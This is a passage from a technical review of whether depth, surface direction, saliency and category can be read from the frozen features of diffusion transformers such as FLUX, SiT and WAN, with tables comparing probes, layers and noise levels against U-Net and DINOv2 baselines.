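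Some researchers have fitted linear probes to diffusion transformers, but to predict class labels rather than depth, surface direction or saliency. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measures how much activations vary between images relative to how much they vary with the noise. In the late layers of some models, this ratio was high but linear probes still predicted the class poorly. Activations can therefore depend strongly on the image without encoding a given property in a form that a linear probe can read.

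*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports linear depth probes on frozen image generators. On NYUv2, the RMSE was 0.75 for MAR and 0.76 for FLUID, compared with 0.64 for CLIP and 0.60 for REPA. However, MAR and FLUID fill in an image a few patches at a time, so their activations are not diffusion features in the usual sense. REPA trains a generator's features to resemble those of a pretrained recognition network, which may explain much of its lower error.

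### A linear depth probe on a driving model

The closest match to the missing experiment is in *Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2026). Orbis 2 is a world model for driving, meaning it predicts the next frames of a video taken from a car. Its predictor extends the blocks of Peebles and Xie's DiT to video and learns by flow matching.

The model has two predictors that work on different latents. The detail predictor uses latents from an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct pixels, much like the latents of an image generator. The abstract predictor makes coarser forecasts from latents that imitate DINOv2's features, compressed to 16 numbers per position.

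Mittal and colleagues probed the network by freezing it and giving it a single KITTI photograph with no earlier frames. They took the activations at each position in the fourth-to-last block. A linear layer turned these into scores for 256 distances between 0 and 80 metres, and a softmax turned the scores into weights for averaging those distances, much as in Probe3D. The softmax makes this probe slightly more flexible than Chen and colleagues' probe, because distance does not have to be a linear function of the activations. Both probes read each position almost independently of its neighbours.

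| Features | Latents | Scale of the experiment | KITTI RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base | – | – | 3.890 m |
| Abstract predictor of Orbis 2 | DINOv2-like | Full | 4.157 m |
| The latents themselves | DINOv2-like | Full | 4.574 m |
| Single predictor | DINOv2-like | Reduced | 4.624 m |
| Single predictor | Pixel-based | Reduced | 6.107 m |

Depth read from the transformer's features had about 9% less error than depth read from its input latents, so the transformer does make depth more accessible. But most of that accessibility came from the latents, which imitate a network whose features already suit depth estimation. The last row is the most relevant to image generators, and its error is about a third higher than that of the matching model on DINOv2-like latents. We can't tell how much the transformer contributed in that case without a score for the pixel-based latents alone, or for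 a probe given only the position in the picture.

The pixel-based predictor nevertheless made much better videos. Its Fréchet video distance, which measures how far generated videos are from real ones, was 170, compared with 490 for its counterpart. Among the complete driving models that Mittal and colleagues tested, Cosmos-v2.5 made the most realistic videos on the nuPlan benchmark but had the largest depth error, 6.384 m. A good generator doesn't necessarily have linearly readable depth, so it would be unsafe to assume that FLUX does just because its pictures have convincing perspective.

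Training also affected the result. With clean earlier frames as context, the abstract predictor had an error of 4.355 m. The error fell to 4.274 m when each frame received its own random amount of noise, and to 4.157 m when a period of ordinary training followed. The architecture was the same each time, so a probe score for one diffusion transformer is weak evidence about diffusion transformers in general.

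DINOv2's advantage under the linear probe disappeared with a larger decoder. Mittal and colleagues trained identical DPT decoders, with about 19 to 20 million weights each, on frozen features from Orbis 2 and DINOv2. On single photographs, the error was 3.016 m for Orbis 2 and 3.035 m for DINOv2-Base. These figures come from a different split of KITTI, so they are not comparable with those in the table. One plausible explanation is that Orbis 2 contains as much depth information as DINOv2 but in a less direct form. It also has about seven times as many weights, and its developers trained it on driving videos.

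### A frozen image transformer

Vélez, Polanía and colleagues (2025) tested whether depth can be read from an image diffusion transformer with frozen weights in *From Image to Video*, though not with a linear probe. They used WALT, a transformer whose patches attend only to others within a limited window. They trained one version, I-WALT, on single frames and another, V-WALT, on videos from the same collection.

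For each pixel, their decoder turns the coordinates into a query and uses cross-attention to gather information from the whole grid of features. A small network then computes the depth. Because the decoder can combine features from distant positions, it could recover depth information that no single position contains. The depth labels came from ScanNet, a dataset of indoor videos with depth measured by a sensor.

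| Network | Parameters | Average relative depth error |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 300 million | 10.8% |
| MAE | 600 million | 11.7% |
| V-WALT | 1.9 billion | 12.4% |
| V-WALT | 724 million | 15.1% |
| SigLIP | 1.7 billion | 15.4% |
| V-WALT | 284 million | 18.5% |
| I-WALT | 284 million | 19.9% |

I-WALT came last, with almost twice DINOv2's error. This is the clearest negative result for an image transformer, because the reader was powerful enough to use information even if it was awkwardly arranged. But I-WALT is small, and its limited attention windows may make it harder for the model to use the layout of a whole room. Enlarging V-WALT from 284 million to 1.9 billion parameters cut the error by a third. Vélez and colleagues tested the image version at only one size, so they can't show whether a much larger image transformer would catch up.

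I-WALT's depth scores rose with its image quality, with a correlation of 0.94 across versions saved during training. This fits the idea that the network learns about depth because this helps it generate convincing scenes, but the evidence is weak because almost everything about a network changes during training.

### What video transformers encode

Representing geometry is more useful to a network trained on video, because a moving camera shows how near and far objects shift against each other. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) probed several large video generators, including WAN2.1-14B and CogVideoX, which Gan and colleagues class as diffusion transformers. Aether is a version of CogVideoX trained further on 3D tasks.

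Their probe works as follows:

1. It takes frozen features for four frames of a video, including the first. For the diffusion models, these come from one denoising pass over a noised video with an empty prompt.
2. Four transformer layers process the features. Each layer lets positions exchange information first within a frame and then across frames.
3. One output branch predicts a depth map for each frame.
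4. Another predicts a point map, which gives the 3D position of every visible pixel in the coordinates of the first camera.
5. A third predicts where each camera was and which way it pointed relative to the first.

This probe is far larger than a linear one, and it can compare the frames itself. Huang and colleagues therefore included DINOv2 as a control. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so any connection between its frames must come from the probe. For the opposite comparison, they included Fast3R, which was trained to predict 3D points from several images.

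The table shows scores on CO3Dv2, which has videos of single objects, and DL3DV, which has large cluttered scenes. Depth and point errors are relative to the size of the scene, and lower is better. The camera score summarises how often both the rotation and the direction of movement are right at tolerances up to 30 degrees, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | CO3Dv2 depth | CO3Dv2 points | CO3Dv2 camera | DL3DV depth | DL3DV points | DL3DV camera |
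|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.209 | 0.559 | 0.508 | 0.534 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.214 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 1.576 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.231 | 0.485 | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.748 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.249 | 0.501 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 1.566 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.196 | 0.391 | 0.643 | 0.445 | 1.306 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.151 | 0.284 | 0.736 | 0.323 | 1.051 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.145 | 0.262 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 1.379 | 0.637 |

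WAN2.1-14B provides the strongest evidence that depth can be read from diffusion transformer features. It nearly matches Fast3R on objects (CO3D) and does better on scenes (DL3DV). Fast3R was trained on CO3D but not on DL3DV, which probably helps it on objects.

DINOv2 does better on depth than CogVideoX and Aether on both datasets, but it has the worst point and camera scores throughout. The geometry of the tasks explains this. If a pixel u has depth d, its position in the first camera's coordinates is

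X = R · (d · K⁻¹u) + T

where K describes the camera's lens, and R and T are the rotation and shift between the two cameras. A single frame contains evidence about d, but R and T require a comparison between frames. The point maps therefore measure an ability that the U-Net depth probes never tested, and the depth column is the fairer comparison with them.

The table also doesn't compare video-generating transformers with image-generating ones, because DINOv2 doesn't generate images. The two versions of WALT, one trained on video and the other on single frames, allow that comparison. At 284 million parameters, training on video reduced depth error by only 7%, but improved camera pose by 60% and point tracking by 68%. The strong camera and point scores of video generators are therefore a poor guide to FLUX, an image generator, but their depth scores may be a better one.

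Several checks support the ranking. Halving the probe's width did not change the order of the four networks retested on DL3DV. Huang and colleagues also trained the reconstruction network VGGT from scratch, once with its usual DINO features and once with frozen WAN features instead. The WAN version typically did better with less than a tenth of the 3D training data than the usual version did with all of it.

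Scale had mixed effects. Increasing WAN from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its point error by 23%, but the larger version also had more high-quality training data. CogVideoX got 2% worse when it was scaled from 2 to 5 billion parameters. Another limitation is that the labels came from VGGT, not from sensors, though VGGT processed every frame while the probe received only four.

Huang and colleagues also compared the probe's errors with those of nearest-neighbour matching between views. DINOv2 matched points well but did poorly on the 3D tasks, while the video generators matched points worse than their 3D scores would suggest. The researchers think the added noise gives the same physical point different features in different frames, and that a trained probe can partly overcome this. FLUX's weak matching across viewpoints on HPatches is therefore not good evidence that its features lack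 depth information.

### NYUv2 scores on transformer features

Gan and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of image transformers with U-Net methods on NYUv2. VPD and TADP are full depth estimators built on Stable Diffusion's U-Net. MREP corrects features by applying AdaLN and keeping a normalised copy of the massive channels.

| Method | RMSE | Depth within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
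| VPD (U-Net) | 0.254 | 96.4% |
| TADP (U-Net) | 0.225 | 97.6% |
| Transformer baseline | 0.256 | 95.1% |
| Transformer with AdaLN only | 0.231 | – |
| Transformer with AdaLN and unnormalised massive channels | 0.239 | – |
| Transformer with MREP | 0.220 | 97.8% |

The paper reports that a transformer with the right correction slightly outperforms the best U-Net method, but it does not specify which transformer produced the depth features, which decoder predicted depth from them or which weights were trained. The method seems to have involved much more than a linear probe, because even the transformer baseline's error of 0.256 is almost level with VPD's and well below the 0.350 that V-JEPA 2.1 reached with a linear probe. A better decoder, more training or changes to the transformer's own weights could explain the lower error.

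The baseline depth error of 0.256 is also ambiguous, because it appears under two labels. In the main depth comparison, it is the error for features "w/o MREP", which elsewhere in the paper means features with no correction. In the ablation, it is the error for "Raw DiTF", but the matching and segmentation scores in that row are those of features that already have the AdaLN correction. The text describes the ablation as an improvement over raw features, so 0.256 is more likely the error for uncorrected features. If so, AdaLN reduced the depth error by 10%.

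This gain is much smaller than the one in point matching, which makes sense because a trained decoder can learn to ignore an oversized channel. Restoring the massive channels in normalised form lowered the error by another 5%, a larger effect than in matching, but restoring them at full size raised the error. These channels may carry useful information about layout, but the decoder already had access to damped versions of them after AdaLN, so the second gain might only show that normalised inputs are easier to train on.

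The difference between MREP and TADP is 0.005, or about 2%. With unknown decoders and training, this is too small to favour either architecture.

### Generators retrained to estimate depth

Other researchers have retrained the generator instead of keeping it frozen. The first version of Marigold retrained Stable Diffusion's U-Net to turn a photograph into a depth map. *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Qwen-Image-Edit, a transformer that edits images according to instructions.

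They draw each true depth map as a grey image and encode it with the same autoencoder as the photograph. If z_I is the latent of the photograph and z_d that of the depth map, the transformer f learns to predict the difference between them, and the depth latent follows in a single pass:

f(z_I, 0.5) ≈ z_I − z_d, so ẑ_d = z_I − f(z_I, 0.5)

The formula resembles flow matching, with the photograph in place of the noise. The timestep is fixed at 0.5 because there is no longer a series of steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns ẑ_d into a depth map.

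Training Marigold V2 took less than a week on one graphics processor. Pavlovic and colleagues report that it reduced relative depth error by 16 to 26% compared with the previous best on the depth benchmarks KITTI and ETH3D. The same method also gave leading results on surface direction.

These results show that an image transformer is an excellent starting point for a depth estimator. They don't show that depth was accessible beforehand, because the training changes the computation that produces the features. Marigold V2 uses low-rank adapters, which add a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix W:

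W′ = W + B·A

A and B are thin matrices, so the correction contains fewer numbers than W, but still far more than a probe. *EagleDepth* (2026) adapts FLUX.2-klein-4B, which is 3,072 channels wide, to depth with adapters of rank 256. For a single square matrix of that width, A and B contain 2 × 3,072 × 256 numbers, or about 1.6 million, while a linear depth probe on the same channels has 3,072 weights. The adapters also act inside many blocks, so each block can build on what earlier blocks have learned during this training. A network could start with information about edges, objects and perspective and only learn to combine it into depth during this training.

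Some of the help comes from outside the generator. Marigold V2's training pushes the transformer's internal features towards those that DINOv3 computes from the true depth maps. The second training stage also adjusts the autoencoder's decoder. *EagleDepth* gives its transformer a fixed prompt for a greyscale depth map with far surfaces brighter, so the text may also steer the network towards the task.

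Architecture alone does not guarantee good depth maps. *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes a DiT that generates depth maps directly as pixels. It trained badly and gave highly inaccurate depth until its developers fed it features from a recognition network, such as DINOv2 or Depth Anything v2. Working on pixels was part of the difficulty, so this result does not isolate what pretraining contributes. A better test would apply the Marigold recipe to the same transformer twice, once with pretrained weights and once with random weights. Any advantage from pretraining would show how useful the generator's knowledge is, but not how it is stored.

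The improvement can't be attributed to the move from Marigold's U-Net to a transformer either, because the new version also uses different training losses and a larger generator. That generator had already learned to keep an edited picture aligned with the original.

JointDiT, by Kwon and colleagues, generates a picture and its depth map together. Given a clean photograph and pure noise in place of the depth map, it estimates the depth in 20 denoising steps. But it was trained on depth maps as well as pictures, so we can't tell from its success what a transformer learns from pictures alone.

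### Surface direction

No one seems to have tested a frozen diffusion transformer with surface measurements like those in Probe3D, or with questions like Zhan and colleagues' about parallel and perpendicular planes. The main evidence is Marigold V2's performance on surface direction after retraining.

Point maps offer some indirect support, because they imply a direction for every surface. If X(u, v) is the 3D position at pixel (u, v), the perpendicular is

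n ∝ (X(u+1, v) − X(u, v)) × (X(u, v+1) − X(u, v))

where × is the cross product of the two short vectors along the surface. A network with perfect point maps would therefore have perfect surface directions.

However, small errors matter much more for n than for X. Suppose two neighbouring points on a wall facing the camera are two centimetres apart, and the network places one a centimetre too far away. At three metres, this is a depth error of only 0.3%, but it tilts the estimated surface by about 27 degrees. WAN's good point scores are therefore weak evidence that its features encode surface direction.

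### Saliency and objects named in a prompt

For saliency, the closest result to a U-Net probe comes from Turri and colleagues, who grouped patches by the channels with the largest activations. Without any training, this gave an overlap of about 0.5 with a segmentation network's masks. Chen and colleagues' U-Net probe reached a Dice score of 0.85, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.74, since overlap equals Dice / (2 − Dice) for a single mask. The U-Net score is higher, but the probe was trained on labelled masks, and the two studies used different pictures and different networks to label them. A trained probe on FLUX.2 would very likely score higher than grouping did.

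Vélez and colleagues examined the direction along which the features vary most. In pictures of the activations, this direction highlighted people and foreground objects in both the image and video versions of WALT. In a video of a wrestling match, the image version highlighted everyone in view, while the video version highlighted only the wrestlers. When they froze all but a small patch of a brick wall video, the video version responded strongly to the moving patch and the image version did not. Which regions the features highlight apparently depends on what the network learned to generate. These are example pictures without scores, but they suggest that a linear map could separate the foreground fairly well, since a single direction already does so roughly.

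Diffusion transformers also do well at labelling regions by category. On ADE20K, Gan and colleagues' corrected features reached an overlap of 54.9% at a single image size, compared with 53.7% for VPD and 54.8% for TADP, so the transformer and the U-Net are effectively tied. However, ADE20K tests category labelling, and a network can recognise every chair in a room without distinguishing the one that is the subject of the picture.

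A transformer that processes text and image together offers another way to obtain a mask. Each image patch i has a query vector q_i and each word j a key vector k_j, and before normalisation the attention from patch to word is

a_ij ∝ exp(q_i · k_j / √m)

where m is the length of the vectors. Displaying a_ij for the word "dog" at every patch gives a map of where the network associates the picture with that word, and a threshold turns the map into a mask. One can also compare the vectors that the attention layer outputs for patches and words. Neither method needs labelled masks.

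Such a mask marks whichever object the prompt names, whereas a saliency probe has to find the most prominent object from the activations alone. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the word "sofa" should select the sofa, but a saliency probe should select the dog.

In pictures with one large central object, the mask of the salient object will often match the mask of the object named in the prompt, so a high score for the named object could be mistaken for evidence of saliency. Pictures with several objects would distinguish the two. For example, if a saliency probe selects the dog in a picture of a dog and a sofa even when the prompt is empty or names only the sofa, the activations must mark the dog as the main object independently of the prompt.

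## At which layers and noise levels is the information easiest to read?

In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the same decoder stage, with little or moderate noise, worked best in separate searches for depth, planes, matching parts and animal breeds. In text-to-image transformers, the best blocks for matching parts are about 40% to 60% of the way through the network. No one seems to have published a similar search for depth, surface direction or saliency in these transformers. Most of the detailed block-by-block studies of transformers measure how well a classifier can name the object in the picture, which makes them a doubtful guide to geometry.

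### A common scale for noise

Step numbers have to be converted before settings can be compared between models. With r as the ratio of noise to image, the conversion is

r = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) = t/(1 − t), so t = r/(1 + r)

Tang and colleagues chose step 261 for semantic matching with DIFT. A flow-matching model would receive an equally noisy input at t = 0.42, or step 420 of 1,000. Each step of the classic recipe adds noise with variance β, and ᾱ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to that point. In Stable Diffusion, √β rises evenly from √0.00085 to √0.012. The values of β up to step 261 add up to about 0.42, so ᾱ is about e^(−0.42), or 0.66. The noise-to-signal ratio is then √(0.34/0.66) = 0.72, which gives t = 0.72/1.72 = 0.42.

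DiT-XL/2 uses yet another schedule, in which β itself rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The table lists r for the same step number under each schedule.

| Step | Stable Diffusion's U-Nets | DiT-XL/2 | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 260 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 1.62 | 3.44 | 1.00 |

At step 500 the noise is more than three times as strong, relative to the image, in DiT-XL/2 as in a flow-matching model.

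Even equal ratios are not always equally hard for the network. If a picture is twice as wide and twice as high, four positions of the latent cover what one position covered before. Averaging the four halves the noise, so the content remains legible at a higher ratio. Esser and colleagues correct for this in Stable Diffusion 3 by shifting the timesteps:

t′ = s·t / (1 + (s − 1)·t)

This multiplies the ratio r by s. By the averaging argument, s should be 2 when the width and height double, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses s = 3 for its largest images. The autoencoder also matters, since a latent with 16 channels may keep more of a picture legible than one with four at the same r.

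### One stage of the U-Net decoder

For each of their seven questions about pairs of regions, Zhan and colleagues tried the U-Net's four encoder stages and four decoder stages at many noise levels and kept the combination that scored highest on 100 validation photographs. The second decoder stage after the bottleneck was best for every question, but the best noise level varied a great deal. The last column gives the best of the 40 blocks of DINOv2, which receives no noise.

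| Question about regions A and B | Best step | r | Best DINOv2 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same material? | 20 | 0.14 | 23 |
| Is A farther away? | 60 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Does B support A? | 120 | 0.39 | 40 |
| Perpendicular planes? | 160 | 0.48 | 22 |
| Object and shadow? | 160 | 0.48 | 29 |
| Parts of one divided object? | 180 | 0.52 | 29 |
| Same plane? | 360 | 1.02 | 24 |

Some of this order makes sense. Telling wood from fabric depends on texture, which noise destroys first, while two pieces of floor still look like one floor when the noise is as strong as the image. But each result is only the best setting found in a search, and it may be only slightly better than neighbouring settings. The validation score for the depth question was 99.2 out of 100, so there was little room for one step to beat another.

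The choice of layer is better supported, because other groups arrived at it independently. Tang and colleagues use the same stage for semantic matching. Chen and colleagues read depth from the decoder's self-attention layers on the 16×16 grid, which are also in this stage. Zhan and colleagues explain that the stage before it has only begun to decode, while the last stage is too close to the noise that the network has to predict. To match two views of the same wall, however, DIFT needs the next, finer stage and almost no noise.

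A small experiment suggests that a setting chosen with a probe also works in a full system. Zhan and colleagues took the features that were best for perpendicular planes and fed them into iDisc, an existing network that estimates surface direction. The average error was 13.8 degrees after 1,000 training iterations, compared with 14.6 degrees for the original iDisc after 45,000. But the share of pixels within 11.25 degrees of the truth fell from 63.8% to 58.1%.

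The U-Net search covered only eight stages, so it could not show small differences in where each property is easiest to read. DINOv2 has 40 blocks, and its best blocks for planes are just past the middle, its best block for depth is three quarters of the way through, and its best block for support is the last. A diffusion transformer may also have different best blocks for planes and for depth, but their positions may differ from those in DINOv2, because a diffusion transformer's last blocks have to turn the features back into a prediction of noise or velocity and DINOv2's do not.

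### Where transformers match parts best

Gan and colleagues used a grid search on semantic matching to choose a block and step for each of their four transformers. The step conversions in the table assume that PixArt-α has the same schedule as DiT-XL/2 and that the other models use the straight-line schedule without a shift.

| Model | Best block | Relative depth | Best step | r | Equivalent t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
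| PixArt-α | 14 of 28 | 50% | 141 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 9 of 24 | 38% | 340 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 23 of 38 | 61% | 380 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| FLUX | 28 of 57 | 49% | 260 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

PixArt-α's step number is less than half that of Stable Diffusion 3, but their inputs are almost equally noisy. DIFT's noise level (r = 0.72, t = 0.42) is closest to that of Stable Diffusion 3.5. On this reading, the U-Net and the transformers all match parts best when the noise is somewhat weaker than the image.

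The comparison is less certain than it appears, because Gan and colleagues don't state whether they applied the timestep shift. If they did, with s = 3, step 380 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 would correspond to r = 1.84 and t = 0.65, which is far noisier than DIFT's input. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore report the actual weights of image and noise.

An error in the conversion may not affect the matching scores much. Gan and colleagues report excellent results over a wide range of steps, though their published search covers only FLUX. The choice of block seems to matter more, and middle blocks did best. Block 28 in FLUX is the ninth single-stream block, so text and image tokens have already shared weights for several blocks.

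These settings come from semantic matching. They may not suit depth estimation or matching two views of the same wall, which may need later blocks and less noise.

### Maps of image category

In *No Other Representation Component Is Needed*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested features from two transformers, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, across blocks and noise levels. SiT-XL/2 has the same 28-block design as DiT-XL/2 but learns by flow matching. For each combination of block and noise level, they averaged the features over all positions, normalised each channel and trained a linear layer to predict the ImageNet category.

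Accuracy generally rose as the noise fell. In SiT it also rose from block to block until about block 20, then declined. Jiang and colleagues think the last blocks have to discard some category information to produce fine detail. DiT showed a similar pattern, with small differences in which blocks gave high accuracy.

They used this pattern to improve training. An early block, given a noisier input, learns to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the same network computes at a later block from a less noisy input. They chose the later block separately for each model size:

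| Model size | Blocks | Later block, SiT | Later block, DiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 8 (67%) | 7 (58%) |
| Large | 24 | 16 (67%) | 14 (58%) |
| Extra large | 28 | 20 (71%) | 16 (57%) |

The architecture is the same in both columns, so the training method must account for the difference. The best block of a diffusion transformer therefore depends on its training.

Varying the block and the noise level shows how much each contributes. The results are measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones; lower is better. The base-size SiT scored 33.0 with ordinary training. When block 3 learned from block 8 with up to 0.2 less noise on the time scale, the FID fell to 29.1. It was 31.1 with no difference in noise, and 37.1 when block 3 learned from block 3. In another comparison, block 4 reached an FID of 30.0 with block 8 as its target and 33.2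 with block 12, the final block. The final block is therefore a poor target, although it is the closest to the finished picture.

Yun, Alçalar and Akçakaya (2025) show in *No Alignment Needed for Generation* that training can also move information to an earlier block. They attached a linear classifier to block 8 of SiT-XL and trained it together with the generator. A separate linear probe then reached higher accuracy across the network, especially in the early blocks.

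SiT normally receives the category as an input, so a classifier can simply read the label back. This problem affects any probe of category in these models, and Yun and colleagues addressed it by withholding the label from the classifier's branch some of the time. The large SiT's FID was 20.6 when they withheld the label only 10% of the time, worse than the original model's 18.5, and 12.9 when they withheld it 90% of the time.

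All of these maps measure how well category can be read from the features. Averaging over positions removes the spatial information that a depth map or an outline needs, so a block could be excellent for identifying a chair but poor for locating its legs. Normalising each channel also makes the probes less sensitive to massive activations than cosine matching is, so the maps don't show which raw features would be good for matching.

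### Choosing a noise level without labels

Searching over noise levels takes time because each level needs its own classifier. *A-SelecT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a measure that needs no labels. The paper uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 blocks, and tests mainly on fine distinctions, such as those between bird species or aircraft models.

Their measure is the high-frequency ratio. A Fourier transform splits a feature map into slow and rapid changes across the picture, and a filter G keeps mostly the rapid ones, such as edges and texture. If f_t is the feature map at step t,

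HFR_t = ‖F⁻¹(G · F(f_t))‖² / ‖f_t‖²

where F is the transform. The method averages this ratio over many images for each candidate step, chooses the step with the highest average, and trains a single classifier there. For a dataset of flowers, this took 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 16.8 for a full search.

Liu and colleagues also ran the full search, which shows how strongly classification accuracy depends on the noise level. The table gives accuracy at selected steps for 512-pixel images.

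| Step | Bird species | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| 50 | 78.6% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 66.5% |
| 250 | 67.3% | 72.5% |
| 350 | 64.8% | 63.8% |
| 500 | 37.2% | 45.9% |
| 750 | 12.3% | 12.0% |

For birds, accuracy at step 350 is 14 points below the best, a much steeper decline than for matching parts, where Gan and colleagues report a broad plateau. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Two species of sparrow may differ only in a few markings, which noise soon hides, but a wing remains recognisable. The figures are also somewhat erratic, with aircraft accuracy rising by six points between steps 200 and 250, so a gap of one or two points between neighbouring steps means little.

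The high-frequency ratio predicts the best step in these tests, but steps with nearly equal ratios can differ widely in accuracy. For birds, the ratio is 0.6199 at step 1 and 0.6201 at step 300, while accuracy is 72.3% at step 1 and 63.9% at step 300. There is also little reason to expect the ratio to predict the best step for depth, because depth changes slowly across a floor or a wall, and a feature with few rapid changes could describe it well.

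The best step for birds rose with image size, from 1 at 256 pixels to 50 at 512 and 150 at 1,024, as one would expect if larger images stay legible under more noise. An unsuitable noise level accounts for about two thirds of the accuracy lost when Liu and colleagues enlarged the images from 512 to 1,024 pixels, a loss they suggest is due to overparameterization. They compared the two sizes at step 50, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 66.2%, but the larger images reached 74.8% at step 150.

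### Which part of a block to read

Liu and colleagues also compared activations within a block: the query, key and value vectors that an attention layer computes from each token, the output of the attention layer, and the output of the whole block. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first.

On the flowers, queries from block 9 gave an accuracy of 90.6% and values 88.7%, while keys and both kinds of output did worse. On birds at step 50, the scores were 78.6% for queries, 76.1% for values and 68.2% for keys. The middle blocks were best again. Gan and colleagues also found the best features for matching in block 9 of Stable Diffusion 3, which has 24 blocks too, although they used much more noise.

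Massive activations may help explain why the block's output does badly. The output is the running total that contains the enormous channels, whereas queries, keys and values are computed from a version that AdaLN has rescaled. Massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because keys are also computed from the rescaled version and still do much worse than queries.

Adding features from block 12 to those from block 9 lowered bird classification accuracy from 78.6% to 72.5%, and adding features from step 100 to those from step 50 lowered it slightly, to 78.0%. The combined features include all the original ones, so no information was lost, and the classifier must have become harder to train. A low score for a combination of layers is therefore weak evidence against El Banani and colleagues' suggestion that information about a scene may be spread over several layers.

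Choosing the step by looking at pictures of the features is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues did this for birds, they picked step 1 and lost six points.

### A U-Net and a transformer on the same task

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram) compared how well several generators' frozen features support recognising cat and dog breeds, training a small convolutional classifier on each generator's features. This too tests category rather than geometry. DeepFloyd-IF is a U-Net that works directly on pixels.

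| Network and layer | Accuracy, step 25 | Accuracy, step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second decoder stage | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, second decoder stage | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| DiT, block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

At their best settings, the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT are about equally accurate. The DiT loses 5.6 points of accuracy at step 200, while Stable Diffusion loses 1.7. This difference does not necessarily reflect a weakness of transformers, since DeepFloyd-IF, a U-Net, loses eight points. The noise schedules also differ. The DiT's adds less noise than Stable Diffusion's at step 25 and more at step 200, so the DiT's noise level changes more between the two steps. A fair comparison would test the models at equal noise-to-image ratios.

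The best noise level also depended on the task. Breeds and aircraft models were easiest to recognise at low steps, while step 200 was better for Caltech-101, a dataset of objects as different as elephants and sailing ships. Kim and colleagues suspect that some noise makes the features more general, though they did not test this.

They also examined the features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each averaged feature vector as a combination of at most 32 learned components. They then checked whether the images that activate a component most strongly belong to one breed. Block 14 gave the purest components of the five DiT blocks they tried. But the purity score is crude because it is the standard deviation of the class numbers, which are arbitrary. Mixing breeds 1 and 2 therefore counts as much purer than mixing breeds 1 and 30.

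Kim and colleagues' nearest test of geometry was to colour each position by the three directions in which the features vary most. The U-Net's maps separated objects clearly, but the DiT's showed blended colours at every block. They conclude that the DiT contains less localised information, but a few large channels may have dominated the three directions. Gan and colleagues' pictures of transformer features looked similarly uninformative before AdaLN. Jiang and colleagues also saw maps of SiT and DiT become steadily finer through the network. Without a probe for position or depth, the blended colours are weak evidence of missing spatial information.

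### Early layout and lightly noised photographs

Chen and colleagues could read a picture's layout at step 5 of a 15-step generation. If their steps were evenly spaced, the noise was then about three times as strong as the image. This seems to conflict with the searches on real photographs, where the best r was always about 1 or less.

The difference lies in where the noise comes from. With a deterministic sampler, the noisy latent at step 5 and the prompt determine the final image, and therefore its depth map. When researchers add the same amount of noise to a photograph, many other photographs could have produced the same noisy latent, so the network can only estimate a typical one.

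Chen and colleagues showed that depth is readable early, but their probe's error kept falling after step 5, so depth was not easiest to read at that point. Their result also doesn't establish that strong noise is a good setting for photographs. To measure how much adding noise to a finished picture affects the probe, researchers could add as much fresh noise to the generated pictures as there was at step 5, then apply the same probe with the same prompt. Any increase in error would be due to the loss of the original noise pattern.

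For photographs, the best noise level is a compromise. More noise hides more of the picture, but generators are trained mostly on noisy images and don't always produce their best features on clean ones. The bird results show both effects in a transformer, since accuracy rises from step 1 to step 50 and then falls.

CleanDIFT, a method by Stracke and colleagues, avoids the compromise in U-Nets by training a copy of the network to produce the original's features from a clean photograph. The procedure does not depend on the U-Net's architecture, so it should also work for FLUX. Researchers would still have to choose which block to take features from, but they could compare the FLUX copy's depth and matching scores with a U-Net's without first agreeing on how much noise to add.

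## Does the generator use what the probes read?

Stable Diffusion's U-Net probably uses what the probes read, at least for the position of objects. When Chen and colleagues changed the activations so that their probe's output showed the salient object in a different place, the object in the generated image tended to move toward that place. No one seems to have published the same test on a diffusion transformer. Researchers have changed other activations in transformers, such as the massive channels, but those experiments don't show whether a transformer uses the depth or saliency information that a probe could read.

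A probe can succeed even if the generator doesn't use the information it reads, because the probe is not part of the generator. Suppose a depth probe has weights w, and a later layer multiplies the activations z by its own matrix M. If M·w = 0, the layer's output stays the same however far z moves along w. The depth information would be in z, but this layer would not use it. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) makes the same point about a vision-language model, whose output layer might use a different code from the directions that a probe reads. To test whether the generator uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the picture changes.

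### Moving an object in the U-Net

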